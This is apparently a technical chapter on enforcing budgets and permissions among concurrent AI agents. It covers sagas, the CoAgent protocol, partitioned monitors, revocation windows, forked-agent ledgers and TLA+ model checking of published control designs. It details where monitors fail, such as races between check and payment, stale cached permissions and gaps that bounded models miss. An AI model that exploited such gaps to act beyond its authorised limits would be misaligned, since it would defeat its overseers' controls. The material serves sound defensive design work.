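Compensation lets actions go ahead and undoes them if they turn out to be wrong. In a saga, which is a long task built this way, each step has a matching step that reverses it. Actions don't have to wait, but a refund for B's $60 would come only after the limit had been broken. Compensation can therefore enforce a rule about the final state, such as the balance at the end of the month, if every undo succeeds, but it can't enforce a rule that something must never happen.

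An action may also destroy the information needed to undo it, as when an agent deletes a database. Lyu and colleagues therefore divide each tool into three parts. The first saves what the undo will need, such as a copy of the database, the second performs the action, and the third reverses it. Tools that make payments or send emails don't have the third part.

Undoing one action can break later ones. Suppose A reserves stock, B ships an order from that stock, and the software then cancels A's reservation. The records now show an order shipped from stock that nobody had reserved. Chang and Geng's gate blocks an undo that would leave another active entry without something it depends on. This keeps the records consistent, but the original mistake may have to stay until someone has dealt with everything that depends on it.

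### Notification and repair in CoAgent

Locks make agents wait even when a change would not have affected them, and optimistic commit discards all of an agent's work because of one outdated value. Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to avoid both problems. When something an agent has read changes, CoAgent notifies the agent, whose language model determines whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps.

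If agents only notify each other of changes, they could keep correcting their results forever. Suppose agent A must set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B must set *y* to half of *x*. Each write makes the other agent's result wrong. CoAgent prevents this loop by ranking the agents at the start and sending notifications only from earlier agents to later ones. The final result should be the same as if the agents had run one at a time in rank order. If A ranks first, A sets *x* once, B adjusts *y* once, and both stop.

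The protocol has four rules:

1. When an agent reads, it receives the value left by itself and earlier-ranked agents. The software hides writes by later-ranked agents.
2. When an agent writes, the change takes effect immediately. If a later-ranked agent has already changed the same object, the software undoes that change, applies the earlier agent's write and then restores the correct order. It can skip this if the later write replaces the whole value anyway.
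3. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, the software sends the later agent the new value. That agent can keep, change or withdraw what it did.
4. A write that the software can't undo has to wait until all earlier-ranked agents have committed.

In the canary incident, A ranked first. At 15.7 seconds A repaired the service whose image B had copied, and CoAgent notified B. B read the image again, saw that only the canary's image was wrong, and replaced it with one command. This completed the repair 6.4 seconds after A's write. The run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than the uncoordinated run that left the canary on the bad image.

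Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the result is serializable once every agent has finished and handled its notifications. They construct an imaginary run in which each read and write happens once, at its agent's place in the ranking. The writes in the real run leave the same final state because the software has undone and reordered any that arrived in the wrong order. The reads match because an agent that received a late value has repaired its work as though it had read that value from the beginning. Every dependency in the imaginary run points from an earlier agent to a later one, so there can be no cycles, and the run is equivalent to the serial order given by the ranks.

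The argument makes three assumptions about each agent. First, the agent succeeds at its task when it runs alone from a suitable state, whatever order the tasks run in. Second, it acts only through registered tools that correctly declare what they read and write, and it handles each notification before its next action. Third, it repairs its work correctly, changing exactly the operations that depended on the old value.

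The proof of serializability depends mainly on the assumption that the agent makes repairs correctly. An ordinary database gets serializability from software that behaves the same way every time, but CoAgent relies on a language model's judgement. In five of the 100 trials with CoAgent, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but the proof doesn't apply to any run in which the model gets a repair wrong.

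The guarantee also covers only the final state, and the state along the way can break a policy. Take the two backups, at least one of which must stay on, and suppose A ranks before B:

1. B sees that both backups are on and switches off the second.
2. A checks the backups. Because B ranks later, the software hides B's change, and A sees both as on.
3. A switches off the first backup. Neither is now on.
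4. CoAgent notifies B, which switches the second backup on again.

The final state is correct, but the company had no backup for as long as B's model took to respond. Admissibility at commit would have stopped A in step 3.

Payments fall under the fourth rule. B can plan its purchase while A works, but it can't pay until A has committed, even if that takes an hour. By then B has been notified that the total is $60 and should give up its purchase. But if B misjudges the notification, the protocol won't block its payment. The example also doesn't strictly meet the first assumption, because two agents that each need $60 can't both succeed with $100. CoAgent can help agents keep their plans up to date, but the company still needs a reservation or a conditional write to enforce the limit.

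CoAgent was clearly faster than the older methods. Across the ten workloads, it was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within about 5% of serial correctness. Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from each of two existing benchmarks and wrote a second task to conflict with each one, and every trial had only two agents. The results therefore don't show how CoAgent performs with dozens of agents or with conflicts that weren't designed for the test.

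A language model can also write the declarations in the second assumption. When a system lacks suitable tools, a separate agent called the ToolSmith writes them, declares what each one reads and changes, and supplies the undo step. It built 25 tools over 71 tasks on a live cluster. The number of tasks solved rose from 45 to 63, at 0.86 times the cost of an agent with an ordinary command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the growing set of tools, which pointed the agent towards likely faults, so the result provides little evidence about concurrency. If the ToolSmith leaves something out of a declaration, CoAgent won't notify the agents that depend on it, and their ability to make repairs won't help.

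## Enforcement spread over several machines

Every design so far that protects the $100 limit uses a single mechanism, such as a lock, a database record or a gate, to put the steps of A and B in order. A company may instead run several monitors on different machines, each with its own copy of the policy and the payment history. It might do this because its agents work in several regions, or so that one broken machine doesn't stop all work. The monitors then have to exchange messages to keep their copies consistent, and messages can arrive late or not at all.

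Speed is rarely a good reason to spread enforcement for agents over several machines. A message to another continent and back takes a few tenths of a second, which is little compared with the time a language model takes to produce its output. The delay from using a single ledger is therefore acceptable as long as the network works.

### Two monitors that lose contact

Suppose monitor 1 serves agent A and monitor 2 serves agent B. Both have recorded a total of $0 when the connection between them fails. The company wants three things:

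- The total never exceeds $100.
- A monitor approves every request that the limit allows.
- A monitor answers within ten seconds, even if the connection is still down.

No program can provide all three. Consider three possible runs, in each of which the connection stays down for longer than ten seconds:

| Run | Monitor 1 receives | Monitor 2 receives | What the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for $60 | Nothing | The payment by A |
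| 2 | Nothing | A request for $60 | The payment by B |
| 3 | A request for $60 | A request for $60 | Only one of the payments |

In run 1, monitor 1 has to approve A's payment within ten seconds, because the total would be only $60. In run 3, monitor 1 has the same records and request as in run 1 and again gets no message from monitor 2, so the same program approves the payment. Monitor 2 likewise can't distinguish run 3 from run 2, so it approves B's payment, which brings the company's spending to $120.

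The company therefore has to accept that a monitor will sometimes refuse a permissible request, wait for the connection to return, or risk overspending. Only one monitor needs to refuse or wait. If only monitor 1 may approve payments during an outage, run 1 ends well, but in run 2 monitor 2 refuses B even though nobody else has spent anything.

Random choices don't help much. If the monitors approve with independent probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they overspend in run 3 with probability *p*₁*p*₂, which is zero only if one of them never approves. They could instead agree before the outage on a random list of which monitor may approve at which time, which is safe but limits *p*₁ + *p*₂ to at most 1.

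The argument also applies to slow connections, because a monitor that has received no reply can't tell a delayed message from a lost one. The general result, known as the CAP theorem, is that a system whose parts lose contact can keep its data consistent or keep serving every request, but not both.

### Dividing the budget

The usual solution is to divide the money between the monitors before they lose contact. Each monitor gets $50 and approves payments only from its own share. If neither approves more than $50, the total can't exceed $100 under any schedule, even if the monitors exchange no messages. Each monitor still has to check its balance and reserve the payment in one step, because otherwise it could approve payments by two agents against the same money.

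The drawback is that both monitors refuse a $60 request, even when the whole $100 budget is unspent. With ten monitors and equal shares, none can approve a payment above $10. Shares can also run out unevenly. If all the work is in A's region, monitor 1 can approve no more payments after $50, while the other $50 is unused. Dividing the budget works well for many small payments spread evenly across the monitors, but badly for a few large purchases.

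While the connection works, the monitors can move money between their shares, provided they do it in the right order:

1. Monitor 2 lowers its own share from $50 to $40.
2. It sends monitor 1 a numbered message that transfers $10.
3. Monitor 1 raises its share to $60 and records the number, so that a repeated message adds nothing.

Between the first and last steps, the shares add up to $90. If the message gets lost, nobody can use the $10 until monitor 2 resends the message, but the limit holds. If monitor 1 raised its share first, the shares would temporarily add up to $110, and the agents could spend all of it.

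Lowering the limit is harder. If an administrator reduces it to $60 while monitor 2 is unreachable, monitor 2 can still spend its $50. The administrator can rely on the new limit only after monitor 2 confirms a smaller share or its old share expires at a time fixed in advance.

### Rules that copies can enforce alone

Some rules don't need a divided budget or any other coordination. Two copies can enforce a rule separately if, whenever they start in the same state and each makes changes that obey the rule, the merged result obeys it too.

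| Rule | Change at copy 1 | Change at copy 2 | Merged result | Needs coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds $60 | Pays $60 | Pays $60 | Two permitted payments | No |
| No agent has a permission outside its original grant | Withdraws email | Withdraws payments | Neither permission remains | No |
| The total never exceeds $100 | Pays $60 | Pays $60 | A total of $120 | Yes |
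| At least one backup stays on | Switches off the first | Switches off the second | No backup is on | Yes |

The second rule passes because the permissions only shrink. The copies can combine their withdrawals in any order, and the result never includes a permission that nobody granted. A refusal based on a withdrawal also stays correct. To restore a permission, the company has to issue a new one under a new identifier, because the old withdrawal would otherwise cancel it.

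Approvals are less reliable, because a copy that hasn't yet received the withdrawal of a permission still approves the action. The merge test shows that the copies will eventually agree without creating extra permissions, but not that each approval uses the current policy.

The difference matters in the design proposed in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026), a single-author preprint on agents in regulated work such as medicine. The design distributes policies with a conflict-free replicated data type, a data structure whose copies reach the same value once they have received the same updates. But each machine confirms its policy version only once per epoch, which lasts 60 seconds in the medical example. By Sharma's count, an update that arrives just after the confirmation waits up to 59 seconds. At 500,000 actions an hour, agents can take about 8,194 actions under the old policy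 in that time, even though every copy converges as intended.

That is far fewer than the 168 million actions Sharma calculates for a manual policy change that takes 14 days. But Sharma's target of less than a millisecond covers only a check against the local copy, so a check can meet the target even when that copy is out of date. An emergency signal can force a machine to update early, but only once per half epoch, so a second urgent change five seconds after the first might wait another 25 seconds. A machine cut off for longer than an epoch refuses every action.

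The merge formula is also incomplete, because it specifies the result only when one update was made with knowledge of the other. If two administrators independently set limits of $80 and $50, the system needs a further rule, such as taking the lower limit. Sharma's formal model leaves out such conflicts, as well as agents that act at the same time.

### Revocation under delay

Monitors often save time by caching permissions. Suppose a monitor queries a central server to check whether an agent may make payments, then reuses the result for five seconds. If an administrator revokes the permission just after the server responds, an agent making 20 payment calls a second can make up to 100 more before the monitor queries the server again.

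Calls already on their way add to this number. If *r* is the number of calls per second, *T* the time for which a cached permission is valid and *d* the longest time from check to effect, the number of effects after the revocation is at most

*r* × (*T* + *d*)

If half a second passes between check and effect, the bound rises from 100 to 110 calls. Reducing the validity period to one second lowers the bound to 30, but the monitor then has to query the server five times as often. The bound applies to each agent separately, so 50 agents with the same permission could make a total of 5,500 calls under the original validity period.

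The five seconds have to start when the server answers. If the monitor starts counting when the answer arrives, two seconds later, the permission lasts seven seconds. A slow clock on the monitor also extends the permission.

Expiry times also let the server confirm a revocation safely. The server stops renewing the permission, waits five seconds plus a margin for clock errors and unfinished calls, and only then reports the revocation as complete. Up to 110 calls may still take effect, all of them before the confirmation. This works even if the server can't reach the monitor, because the monitor's permissions expire without a message. However, a monitor cut off for more than five seconds has to refuse everything.

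### Stale-safe decisions

Old information is more dangerous for some decisions than for others. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) studies groups whose members read encrypted documents offline. Software on each member's computer decides whether to open a document, using membership records that it periodically refreshes from a server. In the paper's example policy, a reader may open a document only if both still belong to the group and the document was added after the reader joined.

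Suppose the computer refreshes its records at 10:00, the administrator removes the member at 10:10, and a colleague adds a report at 10:20. At 10:30 the former member tries to open the report. The computer still lists her as a member, and the report's timestamp is later than the date she joined, so a simple check lets her read it even though she was never allowed to. A document added at 9:30 is less of a problem, because the refresh at 10:00 confirmed that she was allowed to read it at that time.

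Krishnan and colleagues define two main properties. Under weak stale-safety, the software may act only if it can verify that the action was authorized at some point in the recent past. It would open the older document but not the report. Under strong stale-safety, the action must have been authorized at some point after the request and before the action. If *t*_r is the time of the request, *t*_a a time when the action was verifiably authorized and *t*_p the time when the software performs it, the conditions are:

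- Weak: *t*_a ≤ *t*_p
- Strong: *t*_r ≤ *t*_a ≤ *t*_p

Each property also has a time-bounded version, which adds *t*_p − *t*_a ≤ Δ for a chosen maximum age Δ.

Krishnan and colleagues wrote the properties in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so that a machine could check them. They described the software on the member's computer as a finite state machine that violated the weakest property, then changed it to satisfy that property. Krishnan's dissertation, *Group-Centric Secure Information Sharing Models*, extends this to the parts that store membership information, make decisions and enforce them. Krishnan modelled all three as finite state machines and verified by model checking that the model satisfied the stale-safe properties.

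Even the strong property is weaker than admissibility at commit, because an administrator can revoke a permission between *t*_a and *t*_p. It also doesn't protect a shared total. In schedule 2, the monitor checks each payment after the request and before the money leaves, so both payments satisfy strong stale-safety, but the company still spends $120.

### The new enemy problem

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google uses to store and check permissions for services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. It holds more than two trillion access control lists, which state who may do what with an object, and keeps copies in tens of data centres. Most checks use a nearby copy that may be slightly out of date.

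An out-of-date copy of an access list can produce what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add new text. If Bob's next request goes to a copy of the list that still includes him, he can read the new text. Similarly, if Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves new documents into it, a copy that has received Charlie's change but not Alice's would give Bob access to those documents. A company runs the same risk if it removes a compromised agent from a folder, then has another agent save customer data there.

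Zanzibar prevents the folder problem with timestamps. Google's Spanner database gives every change a timestamp, and a change that could have influenced another gets the earlier timestamp. Each check reads all the lists as they stood at a single timestamp. A check that includes Charlie's move must therefore also include Bob's removal.

For new text in an existing document, Zanzibar also uses a token called a zookie:

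1. When Charlie is about to save the text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may. Zanzibar checks the latest lists and returns a zookie with a timestamp later than Bob's removal.
2. The application saves the text and the zookie together in one write.
3. When Bob tries to read the document, the application sends the zookie with its request. Zanzibar may use any version of the lists at least as recent as the zookie, and all of those exclude Bob.

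The lists only have to be recent enough for the content they protect, so Zanzibar can answer more than 95% of checks within ten milliseconds. Bob might still be able to read the old text briefly, because its zookie is older.

A payment has no stored content to which an application could attach a zookie, so the method doesn't transfer directly to the shared account. Zanzibar ensures that readers of new content are subject to recent permissions, but it doesn't make a permission check atomic with the change it authorizes. When Charlie saves his text, the application doesn't have to check his permission in the same transaction, so an administrator could remove him between the check and the save.

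### Credentials from several issuers

Zanzibar can read every list at one timestamp because Google controls them all. An agent dealing with an outside supplier might need an insurance certificate and a bank guarantee, which two other organisations issue and can withdraw. In *Safety and consistency in policy-based authorization systems*, Lee and Winslett (2006) studied systems that collect such credentials over time to prove that access is allowed. They point out that the collected credentials resemble a partial snapshot, but that these systems had no consistent global state in which to check the policy.

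Suppose the agent's software confirms the supplier's insurance certificate at 10:01, the insurer withdraws it at 10:03, and the bank issues its guarantee at 10:05. Each credential is valid when the software checks it, but the two are never valid at the same time, so the supplier never meets a policy that requires both at once.

Lee and Winslett argue that the consistency needed depends only on the security requirements of whoever evaluates the policy. The other parties therefore have little incentive to join complicated schemes for keeping everyone's data consistent. This is a problem for the condition He and Yu propose, which may depend on the issuers' cooperation.

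Without the issuers' help, the evaluator can confirm that all the credentials were valid at the same moment by collecting every credential and then checking each one again. If withdrawals are permanent and every second check succeeds, each credential was valid from its first check to its second, so all of them were valid at the moment between the two rounds. In the example, the second check would find that the insurer had withdrawn the certificate. But an issuer can still withdraw a credential after the second check, so this method does not establish admissibility at commit.

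### Authority across forked agents

Copying an agent can duplicate its authority, just as copying a monitor can duplicate its budget. In the October preprint *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider agents that rewrite their own code and may leave several successors running. In their example, an agent with a budget of 100 units produces two successors. Each passes a separate check against the original grant and receives 100 units, so together they can spend 200.

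Zhu and Wang prevent this with a ledger outside the agents' control. It gives each generation, meaning each version of an agent, its own identity and budget. When an agent forks, a single transaction retires the parent and activates its children, whose budgets can't add up to more than the parent had left. If *c* is everything the family has spent, *b*_g the money left to each active generation *g*, and *G* the original grant, then

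*c* + Σ *b*_g ≤ *G*

Suppose a parent with 100 units spends 30, then forks into children with 40 and 30. The sum is 30 + 40 + 30 = 100. If the first child spends 15, *c* rises to 45 and that child's remainder falls to 25, so the sum is still 100. A payment only moves money from *b*_g to *c*, and a fork can't increase what is left, so no sequence of payments and forks can raise the sum.

Permissions can't be divided like money, so the reference implementation allows only one active generation to hold each type of permission. The children in the example couldn't both pay suppliers unless the company had registered their payments as two different types. The general model is more flexible and counts how many agents hold the same permission.

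Each generation also carries identifiers for all its ancestors. When the company revokes an ancestor's authority, the ledger adds that ancestor's identifier to a list that only grows. The ledger then rejects new actions by every descendant, including any that were offline and received no message about the revocation. Restoring an earlier version of an agent creates a new generation, so it doesn't bring back money already spent or permissions already revoked.

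Zhu and Wang prove that forks conserve authority, that a revocation blocks all new actions by descendants, and that parent and child never hold the transferred authority at the same time. The proofs assume a durable ledger that processes all payments, forks and revocations in one serial order and never rewrites its records. They also assume that every effect goes through the ledger's check and that the records are authentic. The prototype doesn't authenticate callers or verify digital signatures, so a company would have to add both.

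A monitor can spend its $50 share while cut off, but a child with a budget has to reach the ledger for every action. This is the refusal option in the partition argument. A revocation applies to the very next request, but the company's agents stop working when they lose contact with the ledger. A payment that the ledger accepted before the revocation may still reach the supplier afterwards.

### Commitments between organisations

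Separate companies are unlikely to share a ledger. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026), a preprint by two IBM employees, describes an airline whose agent books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. The airline's ledger holds its budget, and each hotel's ledger holds its rooms. Each company's monitor, which the paper calls a gateway, controls what the agents can commit.

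Suppose a hotel offers 120 rooms at 600 UAE dirhams each, or 72,000 dirhams in total:

1. In one transaction, the airline's gateway checks that 72,000 dirhams are available, reserves them and stores its acceptance of that exact offer.
2. It sends the acceptance to the hotel.
3. The hotel's gateway has a single durable decision slot for this version of the offer. In one transaction, it writes either a confirmation, which allocates the rooms, or a closure, which ends the offer. It can't change the decision later.
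4. If the airline receives a confirmation, its gateway moves the 72,000 dirhams from reserved to committed. If it receives a closure, it releases them.

If the hotel doesn't answer by the deadline, the airline keeps the money reserved because a confirmation may still be on its way. A monitor must do the same when a bank doesn't reply. Suppose the airline has a budget of 200,000 dirhams and has reserved 72,000 for this hotel and 58,000 and 52,000 for two others. If it released the 72,000 at the deadline, it could commit another 90,000 elsewhere. A late confirmation from the first hotel would then bring its obligations to 272,000.

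Eberhardt and Habiba prove three properties. The total of the airline's committed and reserved money never exceeds its budget, because only an acceptance increases that total, and the gateway checks the budget in the same transaction. One version of an offer can't be both confirmed and closed, because the first decision in the slot is final. Every confirmed offer stays backed by reserved or committed money, because the airline releases a reservation only after a closure, and a confirmed offer can't be closed.

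The proofs require two ledgers rather than one. Each ledger must be durable and process its own transactions in a serial order, and every program that uses the money or the rooms must follow the same rules. If the hotel also sells rooms through a separate booking site, the gateway could confirm 120 rooms that the site has already sold. The proofs also assume both gateways are honest. A signed confirmation shows who made the promise, but a dishonest hotel could sign one without having any rooms.

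Eberhardt and Habiba have built a test version of the messaging system but not the gateways. They explored a small model of two deals, and the properties held in every reachable state. When they changed the model to release money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its backing.

The design avoids a shared total across companies, since only the airline controls its budget and only the hotel controls its rooms. But this safety requires the airline to wait for the hotel's decision. If the decision never arrives, the 72,000 dirhams stay reserved indefinitely, and the airline can't use them to book rooms elsewhere.

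## Model checking every schedule of a finite model

An engineer reasoning about a design by hand can easily overlook an interleaving that breaks the $100 limit. To use a model checker, the engineer describes the system as a few variables and the steps that change them, then states a property that should always hold. The checker automatically searches for a reachable state that breaks the property.

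The agent projects in this section all use TLC and its specification language, TLA+, which Leslie Lamport designed.

### The shared account in TLA+

In this specification, each agent asks once for $60, and the check and the payment are separate steps.

```
---------------- MODULE Budget ----------------
EXTENDS Integers
CONSTANT Agents
VARIABLES total, step

Init == /\ total = 0
        /\ step = [a \in Agents |-> "ready"]

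Check(a) == /\ step[a] = "ready"
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![a] =
                 IF total + 60 <= 100 THEN "approved" ELSE "refused"]
            /\ total' = total

Spend(a) == /\ step[a] = "approved"
            /\ total' = total + 60
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![a] = "paid"]

Next == \E a \in Agents : Check(a) \/ Spend(a)

WithinLimit == total <= 100
===============================================
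```

`==` introduces a definition, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or" and `\E` means "there is". A prime marks a variable's value after the step, so `total' = total + 60` means the new total is the old one plus 60. The variable `step` records how far each agent has got, and `EXCEPT` changes one agent's entry and keeps the rest.

`Init` describes the starting state. `Check` and `Spend` are actions, each defined by when it can happen and what it changes. `Next` lets any agent take any step open to it. The specification doesn't fix the order in which agents act, so it covers every schedule. `WithinLimit` is the invariant, the statement that should be true in every reachable state.

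TLC starts from the initial state and works outwards, first to all the states one step away, then to those two steps away, and so on. With two agents, it finds 11 states:

| Steps taken | New states (agent A, agent B, total) |
|---|---|
| 0 | ready, ready, $0 |
| 1 | approved, ready, $0; ready, approved, $0 |
| 2 | approved, approved, $0; paid, ready, $60; ready, paid, $60 |
| 3 | paid, refused, $60; refused, paid, $60; paid, approved, $60; approved, paid, $60 |
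| 4 | paid, paid, $120 |

The last state violates `WithinLimit`, so TLC stops and prints a route to it, called a counterexample trace:

1. A checks at a total of $0 and gets approval.
2. B checks at a total of $0 and gets approval.
3. A pays, and the total becomes $60.
4. B pays, and the total becomes $120.

This is schedule 2. TLC could equally print schedule 3, 4 or 5, depending on the order in which it tries the agents. Because it searches level by level, no shorter route to a violation exists. (Some runs of this model end with nothing left to do, which TLC treats as a deadlock by default, so the engineer has to switch that check off.)

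### Merging the two steps

To model a monitor that checks and pays in one step, the engineer replaces `Check` and `Spend` with a single action:

```
Pay(a) == /\ step[a] = "ready"
          /\ IF total + 60 <= 100
             THEN /\ total' = total + 60
                  /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![a] = "paid"]
             ELSE /\ total' = total
                  /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![a] = "refused"]

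Next == \E a \in Agents : Pay(a)
```

TLC now finds only five states. Either nobody has paid, or one agent has paid $60 and the other is still ready or has been refused. The total never exceeds $60, and TLC reports no violation.

Merging the check and the payment into one action changed the model but not the real payment system. In TLA+, nothing can happen in the middle of an action, so the merged action assumes that the real software also checks and pays in a single uninterrupted step. That assumption is fair for a single conditional database write. For a monitor that approves a request and then calls a bank, it removes from the model the fault that the engineer should be looking for. The most important thing to look for in a published model-checking result on enforcement is therefore whether the check and the effect are separate actions.

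### An agent that may ask for anything

The agents so far always ask for $60, and only once. Real agents choose their own amounts and may ask again after a refusal. The merged model can allow this with even less text, since it no longer needs to record each agent's progress:

```
Pay(a, x) == /\ total + x <= 100
             /\ total' = total + x

Next == \E a \in Agents, x \in 1..100 : Pay(a, x)
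```

TLC tries every agent and every whole-dollar amount from 1 to 100 in every state. Larger requests would always be refused and change nothing, so the model can leave them out. There are 101 reachable states, one for each total from $0 to $100, and none violates the limit.

This specification does not include the language model. An agent may repeat itself, ignore a refusal or follow an attacker's instructions, but TLC has already checked the resulting sequence of requests. Replacing the language model therefore doesn't affect the result. The result still depends on agents being able to pay only through the monitor.

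The same freedom in the split version produces counterexamples that no sensible agent would cause, such as A asking for $1 while B asks for $100. These are acceptable for a safety property, because an attacker might cause them. The freedom is less useful for liveness because it also lets agents do nothing, so a specification that requires some payment to eventually go through has to assume that some agent keeps asking.

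### Schedules and states

If *N* agents take two steps each, there are (2*N*)! ways to order all the steps. Only half of these have the first agent's check before its payment, only half of those have the second agent's steps in the right order, and so on, which leaves

(2*N*)! / 2^*N*

schedules. This gives 6 for two agents, 90 for three and 113,400 for five. For ten agents it gives about 2.4 × 10^15, and a program that tried a million schedules a second would need about 75 years.

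TLC avoids most of this work because many schedules pass through the same states. If A and B have both received approval at $0, the order in which they asked doesn't affect what can happen next. When TLC reaches a state it has already visited, it doesn't explore what follows again. The table shows the effect on the split specification with $60 payments when TLC continues searching after the first violation.

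| Agents | Schedules of two steps each | Distinct states | Distinct states if agents are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 90 | 45 | 14 |
| 5 | 113,400 | 813 | 41 |
| 10 | about 2.4 × 10^15 | 990,551 | 231 |

(From three agents up, the specification itself has fewer runs than the formula gives, because a refused agent takes no second step. Three agents have 66 runs instead of 90.)

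The last column uses symmetry. The state in which A has paid and B is waiting differs only in the names from the state in which B has paid and A is waiting, so a checker needs to explore only one of them. TLC can do this if the engineer declares the agents interchangeable. It doesn't verify the declaration, which would be wrong if, say, A had a higher limit than B.

Partial-order reduction also saves work, by exploring only one order of two steps that don't affect each other. A's check and B's check only read the total, so swapping them changes nothing. The two payments can also be swapped, since the total ends at $120 either way. But A's payment and B's check can't be, because the payment changes the total that the check reads. Schedules 2 to 5 are therefore equivalent, so exploring one of them along with schedules 1 and 6 is enough, which makes three schedules instead of six.

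It is difficult to determine in advance which steps interfere in a real program, because this may depend on values known only at run time. *Dynamic Partial-Order Reduction for Model Checking Software* (Flanagan and Godefroid, 2005) solves this with a method that runs one schedule to the end, records which steps touched the same data, and goes back only to the points where a different order of those steps might matter. A version that treats any two writes to the same variable as conflicting would keep four of the six schedules, because it doesn't account for the fact that two additions commute. TLC offers symmetry reduction but not partial-order reduction, which other checkers such as Spin provide.

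### What the bounds leave out

Even with these savings, the number of states can grow too large for any computer to check. Suppose the monitor uses reservations, and each agent can hold one reservation of any whole-dollar amount. A state then consists of the amount spent and each agent's reserved amount, which together come to at most $100. The model has 176,851 states with two agents and about 470 trillion with ten. Restricting all amounts to multiples of $20 reduces these counts to 56 and 4,368. Engineers routinely shrink models in this way, although strictly speaking the smaller model doesn't cover other amounts, such as a request for $35.

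A bound can also hide a fault completely. Suppose each agent asks once for $40 instead of $60, with check and payment still separate. With two agents, the total can't exceed $80, so TLC reports no violation even though the monitor has the same flaw. With three agents, all three can get approval before any of them pays, and they then spend $120. Two agents can also reach $120 if each may ask more than once, because one can spend $40 and then both can get approval before either pays again.

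The usual defence of small models is the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most design errors already show up with two or three of each component. The $60 example fits it well. But the hypothesis is only about typical errors, and the $40 example shows that a check can find no errors because of a seemingly harmless choice of numbers.

### Three published results

Three designs for agent systems have reported TLC runs. Two of them, the Agent Control Protocol and Ethical Hyper-Velocity, appeared in earlier sections. The third is from *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026), a single-author paper on agents that work on shared documents. The design is mainly meant to save tokens by resending a document to an agent only if it has changed.

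| System | Size of the model | Distinct states | Check and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Control Protocol | Two agents, ledger of up to 11 entries | 4,294,930,695 (search not finished) | Decision and ledger entry are one action; the payment is not modelled |
| Ethical Hyper-Velocity | One agent variable, three kinds of action | 324 | No executed effect among the state variables |
| Token Coherence | Three agents, one document | About 2,400 | Permission test and write are one action |

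**The Agent Control Protocol.** The basic specification that Fernandez prints has one variable, the ledger, and one action. The action calculates a risk score from the request type and the resource, turns the score into a decision, and appends the result to the ledger. The decision doesn't depend on anything another agent can change, so no schedule can make it outdated.

The invariants of this basic model follow from its definitions. One is that every approved request scored 39 or less, which holds because the decision function approves only scores below 40. Another is that identical requests always receive the same score, which Fernandez acknowledges is true by construction. With two agents, four types of request and three resources, the model has 24 possible entries and 8,308,825 possible ledgers of up to five entries. TLC can check all of them without reaching a state in which one agent's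 timing affects another's decision.

An extended model adds each agent's history of requests and denials, and a cooldown during which the monitor denies every request from an agent that has had too many denials. Decisions now depend on state that changes, so a stale check could matter, but Fernandez rules out stale checks by assuming "consistent atomic state updates". (The section on the gap between check and effect discusses whether the deployed protocol meets this assumption.) Because each agent's history is separate, the 11 safety invariants can show that A's behaviour doesn't trigger B's cooldown, but not that A and B together stay within $100.

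The headline figure of 4,294,930,695 states comes from a search that didn't finish. TLC stopped after 10.5 hours, when it had filled the disk with 584 gigabytes of data. It had found no violations by then, but the states it hadn't reached could still contain one. The largest two-agent search to finish had a ledger of six entries and covered all 27,648,560 distinct reachable states, and all 11 safety invariants held.

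At this scale, there is also a small risk inside TLC itself. To save memory, it stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state. If two states happen to have the same fingerprint, TLC takes the second for one it has already seen and doesn't explore it. TLC estimates the chance of such a collision as

distinct states × (generated states − distinct states) / 2^64

where generated states include repeats. For the 324 states of Ethical Hyper-Velocity, this is 2.5 × 10^−14, the figure that Sharma reports. For the unfinished run, with 4,648,235,723 generated states, it comes to about 8%.

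The smaller ledger also led to a violation that was probably an artefact. One liveness property requires the monitor to eventually deny an agent that keeps making requests, with the threshold set at four. TLC reported that the two-agent model violated this property, then ran out of memory before it could print a trace. Fernandez explains that the agents can fill the ledger with three requests each, before either reaches the threshold, and the model then allows no further requests. This explanation is convincing but unconfirmed without the trace, and the liveness properties have passed only with one agent. He avoids the phrase "formally verified" and accurately describes the work as model checking of selected properties within bounds.

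Sharma's **Ethical Hyper-Velocity** describes a model with five variables: the merged policy, the pending action, the state of the network, the monitor's verdict, and the state of the automaton that restricts the language model's output. The possible actions are a safe dosage, an unsafe dosage and a case for human review, and there are up to five policy versions. The invariant is that if the pending action is invalid under the policy, the verdict is DENY.

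None of the five variables records that an action has been carried out, so the model can't represent a dosage that the monitor permits under one policy and a clinic administers under the next. For the invariant to hold when an update forbids a permitted action, the model must change the verdict or drop the action in the same step as the update. In the real design, however, a machine can keep using an outdated policy until it next confirms its version. The model has only one merged policy and no outdated copy, so checking it can't reveal violations caused by that delay.

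Sharma also writes that the search covered all interleavings of "concurrent agent actions", which doesn't fit a model with one agent variable. Checking the 324 states provides evidence that the decision logic is consistent, but it doesn't test for races between agents.

**Token Coherence** (Parakhin) adapts a protocol that processors use to keep their caches consistent. Each agent's copy of a document is in one of four states: modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. An agent must obtain exclusive access before it writes. The printed specification has four actions (read, fetch, upgrade to exclusive access, and write) and three properties: two agents never hold modified copies at once, version numbers never decrease, and no agent works from a copy that is too old.

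The model's write action checks whether the agent still has exclusive access, changes the document, and marks every other copy as invalid, all in one step. In the system Parakhin describes, invalidation messages can reach agents late, so an agent could write after losing exclusive access but before the message arrives. The model has no such delay, so TLC can't find this race.

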